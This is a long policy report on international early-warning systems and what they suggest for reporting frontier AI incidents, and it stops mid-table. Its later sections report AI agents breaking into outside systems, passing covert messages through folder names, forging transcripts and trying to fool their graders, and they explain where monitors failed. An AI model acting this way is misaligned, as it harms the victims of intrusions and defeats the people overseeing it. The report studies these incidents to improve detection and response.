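By the late 1990s, Russia's missile-warning system was in poor condition. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) explains that most of its radars stood outside Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, and that its satellites could not detect missiles launched from the sea. Geography also left Russia less time to confirm an attack. In most of Podvig's scenarios, the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radar 20 to 25 minutes before the first missile landed, while Russia might have to wait until 15 or even 10 minutes before impact.

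In January 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine on Russian radar. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reported that President Boris Yeltsin came within eight minutes of launching a counterattack. Experts still disagree about how close he came, but the incident shows that a government can receive a warning and fail to pass it to the people who need it.

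Presidents Boris Yeltsin and Bill Clinton agreed in September 1998 to share information on missile launches. Russia broke off the talks the following spring to protest NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. Its officials returned because of the "millennium bug". Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might read 2000 as 1900. Officials worried that a faulty satellite or computer might show an attack that wasn't happening, though they did not expect missiles to launch themselves.

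The Americans set up a temporary centre in an office building at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near NORAD's underground command post. According to Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, eighteen Russian officers worked there between 21 December 1999 and 16 January 2000. The joint watch started on 30 December. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators.

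The crews saw information that NORAD had already processed, and never the raw readings from the satellites. If the system detected a launch, they could share seven facts about it:

- the time of liftoff
- the starting point
- the direction
- the time of impact
- the place of impact
- the type of rocket
- whether there was one missile or several

The Russian officers could pass these facts to Moscow on a secure telephone line. If a screen in Russia showed an attack, the duty officers there could call their colleagues in Colorado to ask whether the American sensors showed it too.

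Russia contributed no electronic data. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* quotes an American official as saying that the Russians did not want to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of their system. The centre therefore relied on American sensors and whatever information Russia chose to give by telephone.

Before midnight on New Year's Eve, the crews detected three Scud missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya, a breakaway region where it was fighting a war. The missiles' range was well below the 500-kilometre threshold for launches the joint watch was meant to monitor. The new year then began without serious trouble.

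According to Steinbruner, both sides found the experience pleasant. But the centre never had to deal with a false alarm, so nobody knows whether a general in Moscow would have trusted American warning data over his own.

### The centre in Moscow that never opened

The two governments hoped to make the experiment permanent, and on 4 June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) gave the cost as $7 million and the completion date as June 2001.

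Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), an American and a Russian would run the centre with equal rights, and mixed crews would staff it. This time both countries would provide data, "in a time frame that is near real time, if possible", after processing it and without identifying the sensor it came from. They would first report launches of their own long-range missiles and nearly all of their own space launches, then shorter-range missiles, and then other countries' missiles heading for Russia or the United States. The crews would try to clear up ambiguous readings together, but each government would decide for itself how to respond.

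The negotiators had put off deciding how Russian taxes and customs duties would apply and who would pay for any damage, and the memorandum did not allow construction to begin until the governments had agreed on liability. These two issues were the first to stop the project. A Pentagon official told a seminar covered by Fox News that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. George W. Bush's administration then put the agreement under review. When Bush and Putin first met in June 2001, the building stood on an overgrown lot.

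In 2006 the United States and Russia settled the same legal questions for a different project, which should have cleared the way for the centre, but by then Russia had a new objection. Two Russian officials said in Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* that the centre's fate depended on an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. Russia did not want to reveal technical information about its warning system to a country that was building missile defences near its borders.

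The memorandum was due to expire after ten years unless the two sides extended it. In June 2010, less than three weeks after the ten-year mark, Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev announced that they would keep working on an exchange of launch data. Twelve years of effort had still not produced the centre, as Collina (2010) noted in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, and it never opened in the years that followed.

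The Moscow centre had no deadline, and neither government seems to have wanted it enough to give way on an old argument about customs duties. The same two governments had got the Colorado centre running within months of Kosovo, when they had a fixed date and a problem that worried both of them.

It also might not have made anyone safer. Steinbruner expected it to be modestly helpful in normal times but doubted its value in a crisis, when false alarms matter most. The reports would not have included margins of error, so Russian officers would have had trouble comparing them with their own readings. Officers who received a report of "multiple" launches would not have known whether there were three missiles or three hundred. Steinbruner thought the strongest possible reassurance would require both countries to share all their sensor data as it came in, interpret it with the same software, and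 be sure that nobody could tamper with the system or suddenly cut it off. By sharing that data, the United States would show Russia exactly how good its satellites were.

Podvig thinks such an exchange could cause an accident. Suppose that Russian radar shows incoming missiles during a crisis and the American feed shows none. A Russian officer might decide that his radar is wrong, or that the Americans are hiding an attack. Podvig adds that Russian crews had learned to distrust their decaying system, which made them less likely to act on a false warning, and that a sudden upgrade could remove that distrust.

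His objection is strong when the country sending the data is also the suspected attacker, but much weaker when both countries are looking at a third country's missile or at an odd reading when there is no crisis. Steinbruner reports that some Russians wanted to start with third countries such as Iran because they thought the Americans would share better data about Iran than about the United States.

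### Calls to Beijing

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The original agreement contained no rules of conduct like those the United States and the Soviet Union had adopted in 1972, and the United States and China added non-binding rules only in 2014. They also opened a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008.

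China has often failed to answer when American officials called during a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, complained that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

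The meetings have also been disrupted. China cancelled them in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

Chinese officers may be silent because they have no authority to speak until political leaders decide on a position. Another reason is that Chinese officials have long objected to American patrols near their coast, and they suspect that better crisis communication would make the patrols safer and therefore more frequent. Refusing a call can also show anger, as when North Korea refused calls from South Korea between February 2016 and January 2018.

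In late 2020, however, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the defence link to tell his counterpart that none was coming. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* argues, based on the maritime agreement, that the two countries can keep up a dialogue if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. This seems right for scheduled meetings, but the 2001 and 2023 cases show that the same people may not answer the telephone in an emergency.

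China's launch notices have been just as uneven. It has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has resisted a formal one with the United States, citing operational security and intelligence gathering. In September 2024, it gave the United States and several others 24 hours' notice of a missile test over the Pacific, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When it tested another missile in July 2026, Washington complained of a failure to alert others, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies demand 24-hour notice for ballistic missile launches*. Forty-one governments responded in August by calling for at least 24 hours' notice of all such launches, without naming China, in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2026). Britain, France and the United States had already called in May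 for a notification mechanism among the nuclear powers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*.

### Three systems with many members

International agencies can collect information from places that no single member could watch, and they keep operating when two members stop talking to each other. But they have very little power over what happens next. The table compares the three best-known systems.

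| System | Who owns the sensors | Who judges | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-test-ban network | The states that host the stations | Each member, from shared data | Members, by their own means |
| Nuclear accident convention | Each state | The state that had the accident decides whether to notify, and the others judge their own risk | Each state on its own territory, with help from the International Atomic Energy Agency if it asks |
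| International Health Regulations | National health services and laboratories | The affected state first, then the head of the World Health Organization | Each state, with advice from the World Health Organization |

### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force because it still lacks nine required ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia. A preparatory organization in Vienna has nevertheless built most of the monitoring network. The plan calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, for a total of 337 facilities. Of the stations, 170 measure ground shaking, 11 detect underwater sound, 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles or gases.

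Suppose a state explodes a nuclear bomb in a tunnel. The shock reaches distant seismic stations within minutes, and the stations send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. Computers there compare the arrival times to locate the explosion, and produce a first list of events within a couple of hours. Analysts correct the list over the following days. A large chemical explosion can look similar on a seismograph, so the analysts also watch for radioactive xenon, a gas that may leak from the tunnel and drift for thousands of kilometres.

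Members can receive the raw data and the corrected lists. The organization describes each event but never announces that a state has tested a bomb. Each government's experts draw their own conclusion. When North Korea carried out its first test in October 2006, the explosion was small and the network was far from complete, but more than twenty seismic stations detected it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up xenon consistent with a release from the test site.

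This restraint makes it easier for rivals to belong to the same system, since the staff never have to accuse a member. It puts small countries at a disadvantage, because a government without its own seismologists has to rely on someone else's judgment. Members can also reject a conclusion they dislike and reach a different one.

The stations belong to the states that host them, so a host can cut off its data. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site released radiation and killed several people. In the following days, several Russian stations that monitor radioactive particles stopped sending data to Vienna. Their operators reported communication problems, while Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Outsiders noticed the gap quickly, which suggests that pooled monitoring makes hiding harder even when a member interferes with it. But no one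 could inspect the site, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection.

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power station set off a radiation alarm. The Swedes found that their plant was not the source and asked the Soviet government, which admitted the accident that evening. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months.

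Under the convention, the state that had the accident first judges whether radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and whether it could cross a border and matter for safety in another country. If so, the state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then report the cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather and any protective measures. The IAEA's emergency centre in Vienna works around the clock, passes the notices to other members and offers experts, but it cannot enter a damaged plant or order anyone to evacuate a town.

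The IAEA also helped to create a scale from 0 to 7 for rating how serious an event is. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, values this shared vocabulary because it lets governments understand a report without first arguing over its terms. But the first rating can still be wrong. Japan reported the Fukushima accident promptly in March 2011, then took a month to raise its rating to 7, the level of Chernobyl. The IAEA depended largely on Japanese officials for its information, so it could add little to what they reported.

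The convention's more basic weakness appeared in the autumn of 2017, when monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. No government reported an accident, and when the IAEA asked its members in the region, none said that it was the source. Scientists traced the wind patterns back and concluded that the material had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied this. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so a state in Russia's position could argue that it had no duty to notify anybody even if an accident had happened. The convention also doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may choose to.

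### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) has the most demanding rules of the three, and it adopted them because earlier international rules failed during the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The disease appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The earlier rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it. The WHO heard rumours in February 2003 and asked about them, and on 11 February China reported 305 cases and five deaths.

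Ten days later, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. He infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Hospitals there didn't know what the disease was, and many of the early victims were their own staff. Chinese officials kept hiding cases in Beijing until a retired military surgeon told journalists about them. On 20 April the government raised its count for the city from 37 to 339 and removed the health minister and the mayor. About 8,100 people worldwide caught SARS, and 774 died.

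WHO members agreed on new International Health Regulations in 2005. When a national authority learns of an urgent event, it has 48 hours to assess it against four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

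If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notice. Because the 24 hours start only once the assessment is made, the deadline does little to make local officials pass the first report upwards.

The WHO doesn't have to wait for a government to report a health threat. It may use news reports, messages from doctors and other unofficial sources, and ask the state concerned to confirm them. The state must send at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses to cooperate and the danger justifies it, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. Its director-general can also declare an international emergency without the state's agreement, after consulting the state and a committee of experts, but the declaration brings only recommendations.

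COVID-19 tested nearly all of this. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website about a cluster of pneumonia cases. It asked the government for confirmation the next day and got an answer on 3 January, later than the rules allow. The WHO informed its members on 5 January. The delays in sharing information about the virus itself mattered more. Chinese laboratories had sequenced its genome in the first days of January, but other countries could not see the sequence until scientists in Shanghai published it without official permission on 11 January. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading from person to person until 20 January.

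The new rules had clearly helped with the first step. Other governments heard about the outbreak within days of the Wuhan notice, whereas in 2003 they had waited about three months after the first SARS cases. But the WHO had no right to enter Wuhan's hospitals. It could learn from the unofficial reports that something was wrong, but not how bad things were.

On 22 and 23 January, the experts advising the director-general could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and he declared one on 30 January. An independent panel requested by the WHO's members concluded in 2021 that he could have done so a week earlier. It also criticized the many governments that waited through February before acting. They had already received the strongest warning the WHO could then give, so China's late reporting does not explain their delay that month.

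WHO members have since added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. The United States rejected the change and left the organization in January 2026.

The International Health Regulations have never solved the problem that reporting an outbreak can hurt the country that reports it. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and their government told the WHO almost immediately. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. South African officials complained that other countries were punishing them for being good at finding new variants.

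## What evidence does a frontier AI incident leave, and who can see it?

Governments own most of the radars, seismic stations and public laboratories behind the warning systems described so far, but most of the evidence of an AI incident is on private companies' computers. A single incident may leave traces with several companies. In 2026, agents from at least four AI developers got into other organizations' systems without permission. These incidents make it possible to compare what different sensors picked up and how long people took to act on it.

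### The sensors and their owners

The last column of the table covers cases in which someone outside the developer runs a copy of the model because its weights are public or have been stolen.

| Sensor | Owner | What it can reveal | What it misses | If the weights are public or stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs and monitors | The company that runs the model | Every command, and often the model's written reasoning | Anything nobody reads, and records an agent has altered | No logs of copies that others run |
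| Cloud and data-centre records | Cloud companies and data-centre operators | Who rented which machines, and how hard they worked | What the work was for | Useful only if the copy runs on rented machines |
| Network traffic records | Internet providers, the organizations at each end, some governments | Which computers exchanged data, when and how much | Encrypted content, and attacks through ordinary websites | Little change |
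| Decoy systems | Anyone who sets a trap | Use of a file or password that has no honest use | An intruder who never touches the trap | Little change |
| Victims' reports | Companies, agencies and people who suffer harm | Damage, and the intruder's steps inside the victim's systems | Intrusions nobody notices, and usually who was behind them | Often the first evidence anyone has |
| Government testing | National AI institutes, with the developer's permission | Dangerous abilities before anyone is hurt | Models that developers don't submit | Anyone can test public weights, but a thief can change a stolen model |
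| Intelligence | States | Thefts and secret work abroad | Accidents that nobody talks about | Perhaps the only way to learn who holds a stolen copy |

A developer's logs are the richest source of evidence about an incident. An agent writes out some reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and starts again, and the developer can store every step. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read the reasoning as it appears and alert a person. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes agents whose reasoning was highly explicit about trying to deceive the program that graded them. But the company had concentrated its reasoning monitors on agents that wrote code for its staff, and its current monitoring system was not yet running on the tests these agents were taking.

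Cloud companies know who rents a machine but often not what the renter is doing with it. The agents took over a customer's program on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform stayed secure, so its staff may have seen only heavy use by a customer. Records from such machines can still be useful afterwards. Skybrian's blog post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's engineers, who recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from logs on a code sandbox, an isolated space for running programs.

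Traffic records have a similar weakness because the agents worked through ordinary websites. They controlled the machines they had taken over by posting instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face, which a script on those machines checked every five seconds. They got some of the data out by having a website-screenshot service load a page that displayed it, then reading the text from the image. To an internet provider, this would have looked like someone taking screenshots.

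A decoy, such as a fake password that gives no access, can expose an intruder whose activity otherwise looks ordinary. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face passwords in a public dataset, checked what the accounts could do and posted the passwords for other agents to use. If Hugging Face had planted a fake password among them, the agent's check could have set off an alarm the day before the break-in. Such alarms are rarely false, though a curious security researcher might trigger one. OpenAI has since said that it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems.

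Government testers, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute, can only examine the models they receive. An internal OpenAI research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Only a few staff used it and OpenAI never intended to release it, so a testing programme tied to product launches would probably have missed it. Intelligence agencies may learn of thefts or rivals' secret AI projects that no company reports. They often share their conclusions but not their sources, so other governments can't check the conclusions.

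Evidence held by companies and victims reaches a government only if someone passes it on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

| Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who noticed first |
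|---|---|---|---|
| From April: Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems during tests | Date unclear | 30 July | Unclear; Anthropic announced it |
| May: Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | Date unclear | By late September | Unclear; Google acknowledged it |
| 18 June: an OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | Mid-August | 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI told the government | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
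| 26 June: agents take control of a software store inside OpenAI | First alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | August | OpenAI's security staff |
| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | By 16 July; OpenAI makes the link on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security alarms, and a combination of several signals exposed the break-in. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and rebuilt the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender submitting attack code from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. An international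 centre that analysed incidents would face the same obstacle unless it had a suitable model ready.

Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the intruder did but didn't know who it was. It reported the break-in to the police and published what it knew on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged odd activity by internal accounts. Investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the passwords. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The link became convincing only when the two companies compared their records.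 OpenAI (2026) announced it the following day.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the incident would have become an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. That seems plausible. OpenAI already did business with Hugging Face and had a harmless reason to call, whereas a Chinese developer that found an American company's passwords in its files might have hesitated much longer.

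Victims' records are also poor evidence of intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It mapped out what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously, but a spy would also behave this way.

OpenAI had seen trouble much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a hacking test, but they advised that the test could continue. After the software store stopped working on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired the weakness they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages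 between agents meant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

More sensors might therefore have changed little, because people had the evidence and treated it as a side effect of testing. Similarly, Norway's launch notice in 1995 reached Russia but not its radar crews. OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and the earlier alert would have gone to an organization that had already dismissed one. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and this new rule seems more important than the monitors.

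The case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, went worse at almost every step. The agent was researching public spending on medicine when it ran into restrictions on a statistics portal. It then used the public reporting page to run its instructions on the server without a password. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why government systems did not detect this. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Ministers first said the agent might have affected three other government sites, and by October Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gave a total of four systems.

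Australia's government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. The breach went unnoticed for about eight weeks, until OpenAI found it in mid-August while searching its old records because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then took nearly four more weeks to tell the government because it wanted to finish its investigation first, and it has admitted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in early September and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Better detection could have shortened the first eight weeks of the delay, but not the time OpenAI took to report what it had found.

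The warning eventually arrived as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message on 11 September. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too. A named office with someone on duty would have saved days at little cost.

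Less is public about the other cases. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* mentions the Gemini breaches and counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to acknowledge such an intrusion this year, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. There have probably been more cases than are known. OpenAI found the Medicare entry only when it searched its old records for another reason, and other developers may not have searched their records as closely.

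Outsiders can sometimes find evidence without any company's help. Starting in May, OpenAI agents that were meant to have read-only internet access found an old feature that let them write to a German programming wiki. The wiki had received about twenty edits in the previous ten years. The agents made roughly 17,000, under more than 3,700 names, to share answers and ways around their restrictions. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) explains that an independent group, the Nightingale Collective, reconstructed the activity. Its investigators still couldn't determine whether OpenAI had been training the agents or testing them, because they would have needed the company's own records to find out.

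### What the independent inquiry could establish

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They could all download software from the same internal store, and they discovered they could write messages in the names of folders they created there. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

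Many of these agents had an impossible task. Their test required them to exploit known software flaws, but some could not be exploited in the required way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat, and one of them assigned work to hundreds of others.

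The two published reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal the solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. These two groups disagreed about motive even though both had access to the same company's records, so analysts from rival governments will probably disagree too.

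METR and OpenAI differ more seriously over the reliability of the records. METR found that agents had developed a way to make a transcript display one command while a different command ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the final logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the agents altered one copy of the record and the monitors used another. Investigators who receive only transcripts therefore have to ask where each one came from and whether the agent could have edited it.

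METR's access was generous by the standards of the industry. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received over a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for their experiments. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also needed help from OpenAI's staff. They thought "PHASEONE" in the messages of the agents they were studying meant a stage of a project, until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Foreign investigators who received only logs, without explanation, would make many such mistakes.

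OpenAI also set the scope of the study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under study as 7 to 13 July. METR says that the formal scope began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the incidents in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and how OpenAI handled its alerts. So nobody outside the company has independently examined why it let the tests continue, which is probably what other governments would most want to know.

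OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed any important omissions. METR also admits that it tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, wanted companies to give investigators full editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. The comments also include a request to name and honour an agent that had refused to join the attack because it classified another agent's uploads as malicious. That refusal would have given a very clear warning to any monitor reading the agent's reasoning.

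### Warnings before an incident

Some useful evidence exists before an incident occurs. OpenAI reviewed the training of its research model and found that the model's attempts to probe off-limits parts of its computer system had become more common during one training run. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. The training program rewarded it for succeeding. A developer that tracked such behaviour during training could warn others weeks before the model reached a real target.

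A government could also run a clearing house to which developers, official testers and independent researchers report newly discovered dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to break into industrial control systems. Staff would check each report and pass it privately to the agencies and companies that could prepare. Security researchers already do something similar when they tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to write a fix before they publish. If a model had found weaknesses in the software that runs power stations, operators could fix them before the model's release, perhaps with its help. Anthropic did an informal version of this when it gave Mythos first to a small group of defenders.

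As with near misses, a vague rule about what to report would flood the clearing house, while companies that feared legal trouble might send nothing. Sharing reports about a model's abilities across borders would be even harder, since a description of a new attack method also helps attackers. Such reports also leave out how the model tends to behave. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face both because they were able to and because impossible tasks and long running times made them more likely to try.

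### When somebody else runs the model

OpenAI ended the July incident by stopping its own tests. By 23 July it had shut down the known work that used the research model's family and secured the weights, and on 29 July it caught one remaining version. If the intruder had been a downloaded model running on a stranger's machines, there would have been no alert inside OpenAI on 19 July, no stored files to search and no developer able to turn the agents off.

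On 16 July, Hugging Face could not tell whether the intruder was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. The company's evidence would have looked much the same in either case. An incident channel works best when somebody can answer "is this yours?" With public weights, every developer can honestly answer no, and those answers would be indistinguishable from a guilty developer's denial.

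Investigators would then have to rely on evidence from victims, decoys and any machines the intruder had rented. Cloud companies become more important because the most capable models need a lot of specialized hardware, which many people who want to run one will rent. But Hugging Face ran a capable open-weight model on its own infrastructure within days of the attack, and a well-equipped attacker could do the same.

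Public weights make government testing easier in one respect, because testers can examine the model without anyone's permission and can also find out what it does once its safeguards are removed. After a theft, the developer still has the original and can tell defenders what the stolen model can do, which is a good reason to report the theft before the thief has used the model.

### How much a second alert is worth

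Because serious incidents are rare, most alerts from any one sensor will be false, even if the sensor is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that one event in 10,000 is a real incident, and that a sensor flags 90% of real incidents and 1% of harmless events. In a million events, it would flag 90 of the 100 real incidents and 9,999 harmless events. The chance that a given alert is a real incident is therefore 90 in 10,089, or about 0.9%.

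A second sensor with the same error rates checks the events that the first one flagged. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it flags 81 of the 90 real incidents but only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless events. A third independent sensor cuts the false alarms to about one.

| Independent alerts about the same event | Real incidents, per million events | False alarms, per million events | Chance that the incident is real |
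|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 98.6% |

A sensor is 90 times as likely to flag a real incident as a harmless event, so each independent alert multiplies the odds of a real incident by 90. But if a second sensor applies the same test to the same log as the first, it will flag the same 90 real incidents and 9,999 harmless events, and the chance that a flagged event is real stays at 0.9%. NORAD requires two kinds of sensor for this reason.

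Even a small overlap in the causes of the two sensors' false alarms makes the second check much less useful. Suppose one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers the second, such as an altered transcript that both use. About 1,090 false alarms then pass the second check instead of 100, and the chance of a real incident after two alerts drops from 45% to roughly 7%.

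A centre also shouldn't wait for every sensor to agree. On these figures, if it acted only when all three sensors raised an alert, it would miss 27 of the 100 real incidents. If it acted when any two did, it would catch 97 but also respond to about 300 false alarms. When two sensors raise an alert and a third, which could have seen the event, reports nothing, the chance that the incident is real falls from 45% to about 8%. A pooled system should therefore ask members to report when they looked and found nothing, as well as when they have an alert to pass on. A report of finding nothing is useful only if the member was able to look, which a developer can't do if somebody else is running a copy of its model.

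Real sensors won't have such neat error rates, and nobody has measured how often frontier AI incidents happen, but the comparison between independent and copied evidence doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If ten governments forward the same company's report to a common centre, the centre has only one independent alert. OpenAI's and METR's reports both relied on OpenAI's records, so their agreement that the agents used folder names as a message board is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate sets of records. The match on 20 July was convincing because Hugging Face's records came from different machines under a different owner. If developers all used the same AI model as a monitor, one trick could fool every monitor into missing an incident.

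A common centre would therefore gain more from one hospital's alarms or one cloud company's records than from a fifth copy of a developer's log, and it would need to know the original source of everything it received. It would also have to collect alerts long before any of them justified action. A country with a single alert and a 0.9% chance of a real incident has little reason to warn anybody, but that alert could be a neighbour's second. Reporting rules would have to set when to pass it on as a formal warning. Members may not have to hand over their full logs for a first match. Hugging Face and OpenAI found their connection with two passwords, a server name and a storage account name.

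## When should an incident be reported to other countries?

One government's doubtful alert may be the evidence another government is missing, but the official on duty has several reasons to wait. The alert may be false, the company will object, and more facts should arrive in the morning. OpenAI took nearly four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach because it wanted to finish its investigation first. With a written threshold, a duty officer can send a warning without asking a minister, and the receiving country knows roughly how serious the sender thinks the event is.

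Very few thresholds exist for when a country should report an AI incident to others. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that companies' safety frameworks handle escalation inconsistently, with no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The United States and China have announced an incident channel but have published no thresholds for it. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that improvising the whole response to an AI crisis would probably take too long and that states need tools prepared for particular situations.

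### What companies must already report

Governments can pass on only what they know, and much of that will come from companies with a legal duty to report.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
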